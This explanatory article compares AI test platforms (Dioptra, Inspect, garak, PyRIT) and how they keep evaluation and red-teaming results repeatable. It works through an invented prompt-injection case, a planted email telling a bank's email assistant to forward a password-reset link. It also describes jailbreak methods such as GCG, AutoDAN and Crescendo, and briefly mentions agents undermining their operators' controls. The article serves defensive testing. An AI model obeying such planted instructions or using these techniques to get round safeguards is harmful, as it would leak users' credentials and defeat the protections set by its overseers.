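# Test platforms for AI models: how evaluation and red-teaming software makes results repeatable, traceable and extensible

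## What a test platform for AI models does

A test platform for AI models is software that runs prepared tests or attacks against an AI system, then scores and records the results. Developers use these platforms while building a model, buyers use them to compare products, and outside assessors use them to check developers' claims. Two government bodies publish open-source examples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains Dioptra, and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the British government, maintains Inspect.

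AI security relies heavily on testing because there is little theory to guide it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, where mathematicians can often prove that an algorithm is secure under certain conditions. No such proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, and engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. Anyone who wants to know whether a defence works has to measure it, then persuade others that the measurement is sound.

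### Why a script is not enough

The simplest test of a language model is a short program that reads questions from a file, sends each one to the model, compares the reply with the right answer and prints the share of matches. This is adequate for a developer who wants a rough idea of how well a model performs, but it can cause problems when someone else has to rely on the result.

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much a score depends on choices that such a script leaves undocumented. They tested five models on the multiple-choice science questions of the ARC Challenge benchmark, using two common layouts. In the first, the prompt contains only the question, and the program checks which answer text the model rates as most probable. In the second, the prompt also lists lettered options, and the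 model has to produce a letter. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with the first layout and 81.3% with the second, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, close to chance for four options. Mistral-7B led Falcon-7B by 10 points with the first layout and by more than 46 with the second.

Those were pretrained models from 2022 and 2023. Newer models trained to follow instructions may handle either layout, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to current systems. Other sources of disagreement don't depend on the model's age. MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, covers 57 subjects, and averaging over subjects gives a score several points different from averaging over questions. One question in ARC has five options, while almost all the others have four. Biderman and colleagues also cite a comparison of three independent implementations of MMLU, which produced widely different scores and ranked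 the models differently.

In security tests, an attack success rate is meaningful only alongside the number of attempts and the rule for what counts as success. Suppose a team sends a chatbot 200 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round the model's restrictions, and six of them work. The team reports an attack success rate of 3%. A second team uses the same prompts and reports 26%. Both results may be correct. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of working, and the second team tried every prompt ten times and counted it as a success when any attempt worked, the expected rate is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The gap could also come from different standing instructions to the chatbot, or from an update to the model between the two tests. Without records of how each test was run, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

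Comparing models is a practical need. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, the US Department of Energy offers utilities and vendors a testbed called Mjölnir, where they can attack different models and see which is most robust "and by what margin". That margin is meaningful only if the models were tested under the same conditions.

### The parts of a platform

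Suppose a bank wants to know whether a stranger could send a message that takes control of an email assistant built on a language model. The *test case* consists of an inbox, a user's request to summarise the unread mail, and a failure condition. The inbox holds twenty ordinary messages and a planted one that tells the assistant to forward the latest password-reset link to an outside address. The test fails if the assistant forwards the link.

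The *target* is the thing under test. Here it is the whole assistant, including its model, instructions and access to mail, but in other tests it is the model alone. In the documentation of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, however, "target" means the expected answer to a question.

The *harness* runs the test on the target. It loads the inbox, submits the request, passes the assistant's tool calls to a mail server and returns the results. The mail server must be fake and sit inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment where the target's code and commands can run without reaching real mailboxes.

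A *scorer* then turns what happened into a result. In this case, the scorer can be a few lines of code that check whether the link went to the outside address. If the question is whether a reply gives real help with a crime, the scorer may be a person or another language model, which evaluators call a *judge*.

A *run* is one execution of a defined test against one target with one configuration. The *transcript* is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results within one test case, and the *log* is the file that holds the run's configuration, transcripts, scores and errors. A platform may also save a *snapshot* of a test component, which is its version at a given time, and the *provenance* of a result, which is who produced it, when, from what and why.

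The log matters more for AI systems than for most software. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop pointed out that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Likewise, if the log misses a successful attack during a test, repeating the attempt may not reproduce it.

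### Where Dioptra came from

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) built Dioptra before chatbots dominated the subject. Its concern was predictive AI, the kind of model that assigns a label or a number to an input, and above all the image classifier. NIST sorts the attacks on such models into three broad categories:

- An *evasion attack* manipulates the input to a finished model so that the model misbehaves, for example by altering a stop sign until a classifier takes it for a speed limit sign.
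- A *poisoning attack* alters the data from which a model learns, so that it picks up false associations.
- A *privacy attack*, which NIST also calls an oracle attack, works backwards from a model to details of its training data or its parameters.

These attacks have to be tested in different ways. An evasion test needs only a finished model and some altered inputs, while a poisoning test usually has to retrain the model on the corrupted data. Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker may be able to do little more than send queries. The attacker's knowledge matters because a defence that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones.

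Researchers had meanwhile produced about as many kinds of defence as of attack. In the *Motivation* section of the platform's documentation, NIST calls the result a "combinatorial explosion" of attacks, defences, model architectures and datasets. For example, ten attacks, eight defences, five models and four datasets give 1,600 combinations, and each new attack adds another 160, before anyone varies a setting. A researcher who tests ad hoc will cover a small share of these combinations and publish a claim about a defence that holds, at best, for the combinations tested.

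*Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes NIST's modular test platform, which lets researchers easily swap datasets, models, attacks and defences, with the ultimate aim of helping to secure machine-learning systems. The NCCoE showed the first version publicly in 2022, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022).

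Dioptra's aim has since widened. When the NCCoE announced a talk on the platform, it described security and resilience as the immediate focus and said that measurements of other characteristics could follow. NIST now presents Dioptra as a platform for assessing the "trustworthy characteristics" of AI in general, which also include validity, fairness and privacy, so a Dioptra result may concern something other than security.

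NIST's project description, *Dioptra*, lists eight key properties that the platform "strives for". Three of them bear most directly on whether a result can serve as evidence. NIST describes the platform as reproducible because it "automatically creates snapshots of resources so experiments can be reproduced and validated", traceable because "the full history of experiments and their inputs are tracked", and extensible because it supports "expanding functionality and importing existing Python packages via a plugin system".

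Snapshots and experiment histories help make results reproducible and traceable, but they don't guarantee either. A result is reproducible if another team can obtain it again from the same test materials, within a stated tolerance. Snapshots of the test cannot freeze a model that a company serves over the internet and changes without notice. A result is traceable if a reader can follow a reported figure back to the inputs, code, settings and decisions that produced it, but a history of experiments may leave out the decisions. A platform is extensible if it can take new tests, attacks, targets or scorers without changes to its core. Extensibility is closer to a plain fact about the software, but it doesn't ensure that a newly added test is good.

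### What language models and agents changed

A program can check an image classifier by comparing its label with the correct one, but a language model returns prose, which can express the same idea in many different wordings. The best automated tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of evaluation. Evaluators can restrict the answers to multiple choice, have a model grade them or pay people to do it, but each method has drawbacks.

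The attacks changed as well. Poisoning and privacy attacks still apply to generative models, but Vassilev and colleagues add a new attacker goal, misuse, which means getting round the limits a developer has placed on a model's output. An attacker can try this by direct prompting, using techniques such as jailbreaks.

In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email that the system will later read for someone else, like the planted message in the bank's inbox. The attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the flaw that allows SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

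An *agent* is a system that runs a language model in a loop. The software carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Hostile text anywhere in that input can make the agent do what the attacker wants. Testers therefore can't rely on the final answer alone. The email assistant may forward the link and then return a flawless summary of the unread mail, so the scorer has to examine actions. The test also has to target the whole application, because the damage depends on which tools the model can reach.

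The test can do damage too. NIST and two other US agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls, as ExecutiveGov reports in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of its attack taxonomy, this time with a focus on agentic systems and a separate index of the attacks on them. (The draft has "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions had "AI", because an executive order changed the term that federal agencies use.)

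### Benchmarks, red teaming and vulnerability scans

People run three rather different kinds of test on these platforms, and a result from one often passes for a result from another.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring rule. Every target gets the same cases, so a benchmark can show that one model does better than another, or better than its own previous version. According to NIST's draft guidance, as described in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026), automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Attacks tend to change, so they meet the stability condition less well.

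A related NIST publication, which Jamison (2026) describes in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. A security team usually wants the second figure, but it is hard to estimate for attacks because the estimate treats the benchmark's cases as roughly a random sample, while attackers choose prompts they expect to work.

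*Red teaming* means testing by deliberately trying to make the target fail or cause harm, by hand or with software. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise in which 324 crowdworkers conversed with models from the AI company Anthropic and tried to get harmful replies, producing 38,961 attacks. In earlier static, benchmark-style tests, the group had found that starting the dialogue with example conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was an effective safety measure. But against live attackers, models given these examples were not significantly harder to break than plain ones.

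But about 80% of the attacks came from about 50 of the workers, so the success rates reflect those workers' habits as well as the models' properties. Red teaming can prove that a failure exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how common the failure is. An exercise that finds nothing may just have had the wrong people in it.

A *vulnerability scan*, a term from network security, runs through a catalogue of known attacks and lists the ones that seem to have succeeded. A scan is practical to repeat after every change to the target, but somebody has to confirm each finding. A clean scan shows that the target resisted the catalogued attacks in the form the scanner sent them, and the catalogue goes out of date. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar conclusion from its own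 experiments with agent hijacking. The center found that shared test frameworks need continuous improvement and expansion, and that evaluators have to anticipate weaknesses nobody has found yet.

The best-known tools each lean towards one of these uses. Inspect is a general framework for evaluating language models, from simple question sets to agents with tools, and other Python packages can extend it. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, which Biderman and colleagues maintain, runs a large collection of benchmarks, each with a documented default configuration, on almost any language model. garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, sends a language model prompts that probe for known weaknesses and checks the replies automatically. PyRIT, Microsoft's Python Risk Identification Tool, gives red teams reusable components for automating attacks, including conversations over many turns. HarmBench,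 which academic researchers and the Center for AI Safety released in 2024, pairs a fixed set of harmful requests with a standard scorer so that researchers can compare automated attacks and defences.

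## How a test is defined and run

Dioptra and Inspect both build a test from reusable parts, but the parts differ. A test in Dioptra is a chain of computing steps, any of which may train a model, attack it or measure it. Inspect tests a model that already exists, using a set of assignments, a method for working through them and a rule for marking the results. The word "task" means a single function in Dioptra, such as "fit a model", but the whole test in Inspect.

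### From function to job in Dioptra

Dioptra runs Python code only. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* lists five steps that take a tester from code to a result:

1. Write the functions that do the work, such as one that fits a model and one that evaluates it.
2. Register the functions in a *plugin*, a collection of Python files. Each registered function becomes a task that Dioptra can find by name.
3. Write an *entrypoint*, the workflow that specifies which tasks to run and how data flows between them.
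4. Create an *experiment* and attach the entrypoint to it.
5. Run a *job*, which is Dioptra's term for a run of the entrypoint with particular settings.

According to NIST's *Experiments*, an experiment holds a list of permitted entrypoints and the jobs that people have run with them. People can start a job in the experiment only from an entrypoint on that list.

NIST illustrates the scheme with a test of attacks on machine-learning models. A training entrypoint prepares a dataset, fits a model and saves it. An attack entrypoint loads a dataset, searches for alterations that mislead a model, then generates and saves the altered data. A tester can use the example's model-evaluation task to write an evaluation entrypoint that loads the saved model and the altered data and measures how far accuracy falls. A road-sign classifier, for example, might label 95% of the original photographs correctly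 and 40% of the altered ones.

Splitting the work this way saves computing time. Suppose a tester wants to try ten evasion attacks on one classifier. With separate entrypoints, the tester trains the classifier once, then runs ten attack jobs and ten evaluation jobs. A single script for the whole process would train the classifier ten times. It would also make the attacks harder to compare, because unless the tester had fixed every source of randomness in training, each attack would run against a slightly different classifier.

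NIST's *Entrypoints* describes two kinds of input that a tester chooses when starting a job. A standard parameter is a value, such as a learning rate or a dataset name, and an artifact parameter is a file that an earlier job produced. The same evaluation entrypoint can therefore test a classifier with a defence in one job and one without it in the next.

### The task graph

The core of an entrypoint is its *task graph*, which the author writes in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data. Each step has a name, a task to call and the inputs for that task. A dollar sign marks an input that comes from elsewhere, so `$trained_model` refers to the output of the step called `trained_model`.

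Dioptra turns these references into a *directed acyclic graph*, in which each step is a point and an arrow runs from step A to step B whenever B needs A's output. "Acyclic" means that the arrows never form a loop. If A and B each needed the other's output, neither could run first. Without loops, there is always an order in which every step has its inputs ready.

The example in NIST's *Task Graph* has five steps:

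- `rng` sets the seed of the random number generator.
- `trained_model` trains a model.
- `predictions` runs the defended model on test data.
- `defended_model` retrains the model on altered data, so that it learns to withstand the attack.
- `metrics` computes results from the predictions.

Dioptra runs `defended_model` before `predictions`, despite their order in the file, because `predictions` refers to the output of `defended_model`. The `rng` step produces nothing that the other steps use, so Dioptra cannot infer that it should run first, and the author has to declare that dependency by hand. If the author forgets, the job may finish without an error but train the model before setting the seed, and a repeat would then probably produce a different model.

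The task graph works on objects in the computer's memory. A separate *artifact task graph* lists which outputs to save and which piece of code should write each one to disk. A saved output is called an *artifact*. Each type of artifact has code that writes it and matching code that reads it back, so a later job can load the saved object and work with it. In NIST's tutorial *Using Saved Artifacts*, one job saves an array of numbers, and a job in a different experiment loads the array, rescales it in three ways and saves a chart.

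NIST keeps the two graphs separate so that the computational logic stays clean. A researcher can then reuse a colleague's attack function without adopting the colleague's file formats, or run the same computation as a quick trial that saves very little. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what to save. A tester who records the accuracy figure but doesn't save the altered photographs can't check later whether a person would still recognise the signs.

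When a tester submits a job, Dioptra puts it in a *queue*, and a *worker* connected to that queue runs it. A worker is a packaged software environment with the libraries the job needs. Dioptra automatically sets up one worker for TensorFlow and one for PyTorch, which are both machine-learning libraries. Both workers run on ordinary processors, and testers who have graphics processors can build workers that use them. NIST also provides a Python client alongside the web interface. NIST's *Create Entrypoints* shows how a single call in a Python program can define an entrypoint with its graphs, parameters and queues. A tester with hundreds of combinations of attacks and defences to set up can write a short program to do it, instead of filling in a form for each.

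### Dataset, solver and scorer in Inspect

An Inspect task combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the test cases, which Inspect calls samples. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the only required field in a sample is the input to the model. Optional fields include an identifier, the ideal answer and files to copy into the sandbox.

The *solver* produces the behaviour being tested. The simplest solver sends the input to the model and collects the reply. A solver is a function that receives the current state of a test case, including the conversation so far, acts on it and returns it. Test authors can therefore chain solvers. For example, one solver can add a standing instruction, another can rewrite the question to ask for step-by-step reasoning, and a third can call the model.

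The *scorer* then marks the outcome. Inspect's built-in scorers, described in the UK AI Security Institute's guide *Scorers*, mostly examine the model's final output. Some look for a piece of text, some compare numbers or formulas, and some have another model grade the output. A metric then combines the scores into a figure such as the percentage correct.

An agent can also serve as a solver. Inspect's built-in agent, documented in the UK AI Security Institute's guide *ReAct Agent*, runs the model's tool calls until the model calls a tool named `submit`. A typical use is a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard format in computer security. The model gets a command line on an isolated Linux machine and has to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The scorer passes the sample if the submitted answer contains the flag. The institute recommends the built-in agent as the baseline for judging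 more complex ones, and warns that it can be surprisingly hard to hand-tune an agent that beats it across diverse tasks.

A tester can replace the solver from the command line without changing the rest of the test. This is useful for measuring the best a model can do, since a model that fails with a simple tool loop may succeed with a better agent. Some preparation is needed whichever agent is used, such as filling an inbox with test emails. The test's author can put this preparation in a *setup* solver, which Inspect always runs before the replacement solver, as the UK AI Security Institute's guide *Task Configuration* explains.

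Replacing the scorer takes more effort. Unless the test's author has added a command-line option for it, the tester has to write some code or re-score the finished log. This obstacle is sensible because a new scorer changes what the result means, while swapping the model still leaves the test the same.

### Repetitions and limits

Because a model's replies vary, Inspect can run each sample several times. It calls these repetitions *epochs*, though in machine learning the word usually means passes through the training data, as it does in NIST's task graph. Inspect averages the scores from the repetitions unless the author chooses another rule.

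The built-in agent also has a setting called `attempts`, which limits how many times the model can submit an answer within one conversation. Inspect runs the scorer on each submission, and if the answer is wrong, the model can try again until it runs out of attempts. The default is one. Each epoch starts a new conversation, so running three epochs measures how often the model succeeds when starting afresh. Allowing three attempts instead tests whether it can succeed when told that its answer was wrong. That feedback is realistic for an engineer who can rerun a failing program, but less so for tasks that allow only one try.

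Agents can get stuck, so testers usually cap how long they may work. The UK AI Security Institute's guide *Setting Limits* covers limits on messages, turns (calls to the model), tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), cost and time. Time can be measured as clock time, which includes everything, or as working time, which leaves out waiting, such as the delay when a provider throttles requests. Under a clock limit, an agent gets less work done when the provider is busy, so the same test could produce a lower score. But working time can undercount, because Inspect can't observe some of the work that happens inside a sandbox, and the institute advises testers to set a clock limit as well.

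These settings can come from four places. The task definition supplies defaults, and code that adapts the task can override them. Environment variables override both, and the command line overrides all three. The variables can be stored in a file named `.env`, which Inspect looks for in the current directory and then in the directories above it. This is convenient for a project with many tests, but a forgotten file can also change every test's temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are.

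The UK AI Security Institute's *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks*, which covers the institute's own published collection of tests, keeps the dataset, default solver and default scorer in the test's definition. It leaves the model, the number of epochs, the sandbox and other general controls to the person running the test. Two runs of the same published test may therefore repeat each case a different number of times, so anyone comparing their results has to check. Inspect can read a complete set of choices from a single file. According to the institute's guide *Tasks*, a researcher can write such a file for the settings in a paper and leave out the model's name, so that others can apply the same settings to their own models.

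### A worked example: the email assistant

The bank's email assistant shows how the two designs work in practice. The example is invented, and so are its numbers.

The test has 100 cases. Each case is an inbox with the same twenty ordinary emails, one of which contains a password-reset link, plus one planted email at a random position. Every planted email includes an instruction to forward the link to an outside address, but the emails differ from case to case. For example, one is disguised as a notice from the IT department, and another is a long newsletter with the instruction deep in the text. As before, the user asks for a summary of the unread mail, and the attack succeeds if the assistant sends the link to the outside address. The attack success rate is the share of the 100 cases in which the attack succeeds, with one attempt per case.

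In Dioptra, the tester could write one function that builds the inboxes, one that runs the assistant and one that looks for leaks. A simplified entrypoint would look like this:

```yaml
# Task graph: the computation
inboxes:
  build_inboxes:
    ordinary: $ordinary_emails     # artifact with 20 emails
    planted: $planted_emails       # artifact with 100 emails
transcripts:
  run_assistant:
    inboxes: $inboxes
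    model: $model_name
    message_limit: 60
results:
  find_leaks:
    transcripts: $transcripts
    outside_address: $outside_address

# Artifact task graph: what to keep
save_transcripts:
  contents: $transcripts
  task: {name: JsonArtifactTask}
save_results:
  contents: $results
  task: {name: JsonArtifactTask}
```

The `find_leaks` function can report the attack success rate as a *metric*, which NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines as a number associated with a particular step of a job.

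In Inspect, the same test is a single task:

```python
@task
def email_assistant():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("inboxes.json"),   # 100 samples
        setup=fill_inbox(),                     # always runs first
        solver=react(tools=[list_mail(), read_mail(), send_mail()]),
        scorer=link_left_mailbox(),             # 1 = attack succeeded
        sandbox="docker",
        epochs=1,
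        message_limit=60,
    )
```

The tester would then start a run with `inspect eval email_assistant.py --model` followed by the name of a model.

In both versions, the tester still has to do the hardest part, building a convincing fake mail server and a reliable check on what leaves it. Inspect's ready-made text scorers don't help much here, because they don't check what the assistant sent. An agent works in a loop, and Dioptra's acyclic graph can't contain a loop between steps, so the whole exchange between the model and the mail tools has to happen inside `run_assistant`. With Dioptra, the tester therefore also has to write or import the code that calls the model, handles its tools, counts its messages and records what it did, all of which Inspect supplies.

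But many of Inspect's ready-made parts are designed for tests of ability, where a score of 1 means the model got something right. In this test, a score of 1 means the attack worked, and this difference causes problems in several places.

An assistant that ignores the planted email does what the bank wants and scores 0. If the tester raised the `attempts` setting to three, the agent would treat that 0 as a wrong answer, tell the model that its submission was incorrect, and let it continue. This would put the model under pressure to do something else, up to two more times. The default of one attempt avoids this.

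Limits can make a model seem more resistant to attack than it is. Inspect still scores a sample that reaches a limit, nearly always as "incorrect", which counts against the model in a test of ability but counts here as resistance to the attack. Suppose the tester had set the limit at 30 messages and the assistant opened its emails one at a time. The standing instructions and the user's request take up two messages, and listing the inbox takes two more, a tool call and its result. Each email then adds another two. When the thirteenth email arrives, the conversation has reached 4 + 2 × 13 = 30 messages, and Inspect makes no further calls to the model, which has seen only twelve of the 21 emails. Since the planted email is equally likely to be anywhere in the inbox, the model would never see it in 9/21, or about 43%, of cases, and these would all be recorded as failed attacks. A limit of 60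 leaves enough room to read every email and reply.

The agent's own prompts can also change the result. Suppose the bank's real assistant would stop and ask the user whether to forward the link. When a reply contains no tool call, Inspect's built-in agent adds a message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". If the model then forwards the link, the test records a failure that a customer might never have seen. The test could also miss failures if the bank's own software handles emails less carefully than the test agent does. To test its product, the bank has to use the product's own agent loop as the solver. Inspect allows this, and the UK AI Security Institute lists the commercial coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI among the outside agents that Inspect can run.

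Suppose the tester raises `epochs` to three, and 12 of the 100 planted emails succeed in one repetition out of three while the rest never do. Inspect's default average gives an attack success rate of 12 × ⅓ ÷ 100, or 4%. Counting every email that worked at least once gives 12%. An attacker who can send the same email to thousands of customers needs it to work only occasionally, so the bank should probably look at both figures.

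### What each design makes easy and hard

| | Dioptra | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the whole test | Entrypoint | Task |
| Name for a single function in it | Task | Solver or scorer |
| Training a model during the test | One or more steps in the graph | Done elsewhere, before the test |
| Running an agent | The tester supplies the loop, inside one step | Built in |
| Scoring | A function that the tester writes | Ready-made or custom scorer |
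| Changing the model | New parameter or different artifact | New `--model` option |

Dioptra suits tests in which the model itself changes. To test a poisoning attack, for example, a tester can train one classifier on clean data and another on corrupted data, then run both through the same evaluation entrypoint. If the tester has saved the datasets and classifiers as artifacts, each stage can be checked later. A tester could also use Inspect to compare two finished language models, one of them poisoned. But the training would have happened outside the platform, so the tester would have to rely on their own notes to connect the corrupted data to the result.

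White-box attacks also fit Dioptra better than Inspect. Many use the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. A Dioptra function can load the saved model and do this directly. Inspect can run a model on the tester's own machines through software such as vLLM, but its solvers normally send messages and read replies, so an attack that needs the weights would require custom code.

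Inspect is better suited than Dioptra to *hosted models*, which a company runs on its own servers and offers over the internet. Inspect has built-in support for more than 20 providers, and a tester can switch between them by changing one option. A Dioptra task can contain any Python code, so a tester can write a function that calls a provider. Dioptra's artifact system is then much less useful, though, because the tester can save the settings and the replies but not the model.

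The tester may not know which model replied. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a provider may pass a refused request to a fallback model, and that a routing service may send a request to a different model from the one requested. Inspect accounts for the switch when it calculates costs, if the provider reports it. The switch also matters in an attack test, because if one model refuses to act on the planted email and its fallback complies, the attack success rate describes the two models combined.

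According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model may refuse a request and then answer the same request on a second try. The built-in agent has an option to retry when a content filter has stopped the reply. A tester measuring ability may want this, since a stray refusal can make the model look less capable than it is. For the bank, the refusal could be the defence working, and retrying until the model answers would inflate the attack success rate.

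The bank may still have good reason to test a hosted model. If the assistant will run on one, the provider's filters and fallbacks are part of the product, and a test on downloaded weights would leave them out.

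## How red-teaming tools generate attacks

The bank's tester started with 100 planted emails already written. Writing attacks by hand is slow, and people tend to return to the same few ideas. garak and PyRIT automate much of this work. They can send stored attacks, alter them, or have another language model write new ones during the test.

### The parts of garak

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, modelled the tool on Nmap, a program that finds the machines on a network by sending them packets and analysing the responses. garak sends prompts instead of packets. The paper describes four primary components (probes, generators, detectors and buffs) and a harness that connects them:

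- A *probe* carries out attacks. Each probe aims at one kind of weakness and may send thousands of prompts in a run.
- A *generator* connects garak to the target. Despite its name, it produces the replies and not the attacks. The target can be a model on the tester's own machine, a hosted model or a whole chatbot.
- A *detector* reads each reply and decides whether the attack worked. Some detectors look for telltale words, and others are classifiers trained to recognise, for example, toxic language.
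- A *buff* alters prompts on their way to the target, for instance by paraphrasing or encoding them. The idea comes from fuzzing, in which security testers feed a program many distorted inputs.
- A *harness* decides which probes to run and passes the replies to the right detectors.

The current garak documentation still uses these names and adds an *evaluator*, which processes the detectors' results. By default, garak takes one probe at a time, builds a list of prompts, applies any buffs, sends the prompts and runs the detectors that the probe's author chose.

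One probe asks for code to see whether the model recommends a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker could register that name and fill the package with malware. The detector looks up each recommended package in a public index, so a reply that fails today will pass if somebody registers the name next month. Derczynski and colleagues warn of a different weakness in keyword detectors, which each catch a single known problem and miss anything unfamiliar.

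According to garak's *Reporting*, a run produces a detailed report, a web page that summarises the scores, and a *hit log* of the successful attacks. A tester who keeps only the hit log can't work out the attack success rate, because the log omits failed attacks. The web page also compares the target with other recently tested systems. Derczynski and colleagues had written that treating garak's results as a benchmark would be "pointless", since each user can customise the run. The comparison may still help a reader spot an unusually weak target if the tester used the same probes and settings as in the other systems' tests.

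Many garak probes combine a method of attack with one particular harm. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes a newer feature, still experimental in July 2026, that separates the *technique* (such as role-play) from the *intent* (such as obtaining hate speech). Ten techniques and twenty intents then give 200 combinations without the need to write 200 probes. The feature also provides for checking the target's behaviour without an attack. If a role-play attack gets a software licence key in 40 of 50 tries and a plain request gets one in 38 of 50, the attack has added almost nothing, and the tester has mainly learned that the target gives out licence keys on request.

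garak's commands change faster than the names of its parts. In garak's October 2026 pre-release, one option called `--spec` takes over from `--probes` and `--buffs`, and `--model_type` has become an alias for `--target_type`. Defaults can be confusing too. garak's package page gives ten replies per prompt as the default, while garak's configuration guide gives five. Anyone who needs to know how many replies an old run collected should look in that run's own report.

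### The parts of PyRIT

Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT in February 2024. Its central component, the *attack*, coordinates the others. Microsoft's older documentation calls it an "orchestrator", a name still found in papers and tutorials. The simplest attack sends each prompt once, while others run a conversation over many turns.

A *converter* transforms a prompt, and testers can apply several in sequence. For example, one can rephrase a prompt and the next can put it into a Word document. Microsoft's current documentation defines a *target* as whatever receives the prompt, which need not be a model. To test the bank's assistant, PyRIT could deliver the planted email to a fake mailbox and then send the assistant a request to summarise the mail. The mailbox and the assistant would both be PyRIT targets, although only the assistant is under test.

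The *scorer* checks whether the target blocked the prompt or the attack achieved its objective, and returns the result to the attack. In a conversation, that result can determine the attack's next message. Changing the scorer can therefore change which attacks PyRIT sends, as well as how it counts the results.

*Memory* is a database of conversations, scores and attack results. PyRIT needs it during the run as well as afterwards, because each new message to a chat model must be sent with the earlier ones.

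| Job | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out an attack | Probe | Attack (formerly orchestrator) |
| Alter a prompt | Buff | Converter |
| Connect to the system | Generator | Target |
| Assess the reply | Detector | Scorer |
| Keep the results | Report and hit log | Memory |

garak is ready to scan as soon as the tester names a target, while PyRIT gives a red team more freedom to assemble its own attacks. The two overlap, though. garak has probes that hold conversations, and PyRIT has *scenarios*, which Microsoft presents as a way to run repeatable assessments across hundreds of objectives.

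In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes moving from fully manual probing to red teaming supported by automation. Testing at scale helps the team estimate how likely a failure is.

### Fixed prompt lists

How repeatable an attack is depends largely on where its prompts come from. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes the tool as a mix of "static, dynamic, and adaptive probes".

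Attacks from a fixed list are the easiest to repeat. To replay a successful attack, the tester needs the exact text that reached the target, any standing instructions or attachments sent with it, and the target's version and settings, such as temperature. Saving the original list isn't enough if a buff or converter altered the prompts. A paraphrasing tool that uses a language model may write something different each time, so the tester has to save its output.

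An attack that worked once can fail when the same prompt is sent again, because the target's replies vary. Sending the prompt several times gives a better idea of whether the attack still works.

### Seeded searches

A search begins with a prompt and changes it step by step, keeping the changes that bring the target closer to complying. garak includes two well-known search methods. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) adds a string of text to a request and uses the model's weights to estimate which replacements within that string would make a compliant answer more probable. It tries a random sample of the promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats the process. AutoDAN creates readable prompts by combining and mutating those that do well.

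The random choices in such a search come from a formula that starts from a number, the seed. With the same seed and the same inputs, the formula makes the same choices. garak has a seed setting, but it is blank by default. (In PyRIT's documentation, a "seed" dataset is a collection of starting prompts and has nothing to do with random numbers.)

An attack found by a search is a piece of text, so a tester can save and replay it like any prompt from a fixed list. To repeat the search itself, the tester needs the seed, the starting prompt, the number of steps, the software versions and the exact weights of the model on which the search ran. Even with all of these, a small rounding difference between two graphics processors can change one choice, and then every choice after it.

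A seed also fixes only the random choices in the tester's own software. If the search depends on replies from a hosted model, one different reply can change the rest of the search. Testers can avoid this by searching on a model they run themselves and then trying the result on the hosted one. Derczynski and colleagues describe attacks of this kind as highly transferable. The tester should record both models, because a search run directly on the hosted model might succeed even if the transferred attack fails.

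### Adaptive conversations

In an adaptive multi-turn attack, a second language model generates the next message from the target's latest reply. Crescendo, one of the attacks in PyRIT, starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden request.

garak's version is called `atkgen`, though garak's user guide calls it `art`. Derczynski and colleagues built the attacker by training GPT-2, a small and already outdated model, on conversations in which people had provoked toxic replies. The data came from the Anthropic red-teaming exercise that Ganguli and colleagues describe. The researchers then had the attacker hold twenty conversations, each with five exchanges, with each of seven models. The share of toxic replies was 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, 17.0% for GPT-2 itself, 2.9% for GPT-4 and 1.0% for GPT-3.5.

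With roughly 100 replies per model, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is about two replies, too few to rank them. The low rates for both may also be due more to the attacker than to the targets, since a stronger attacker might have done much better. The researchers couldn't get full results for Cohere's models because the company's service rejected the attacker's prompts as too toxic.

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that two runs of the same adaptive attack can diverge. A slightly different first reply may lead the attacker to write a different second message, and the conversations can soon have little in common.

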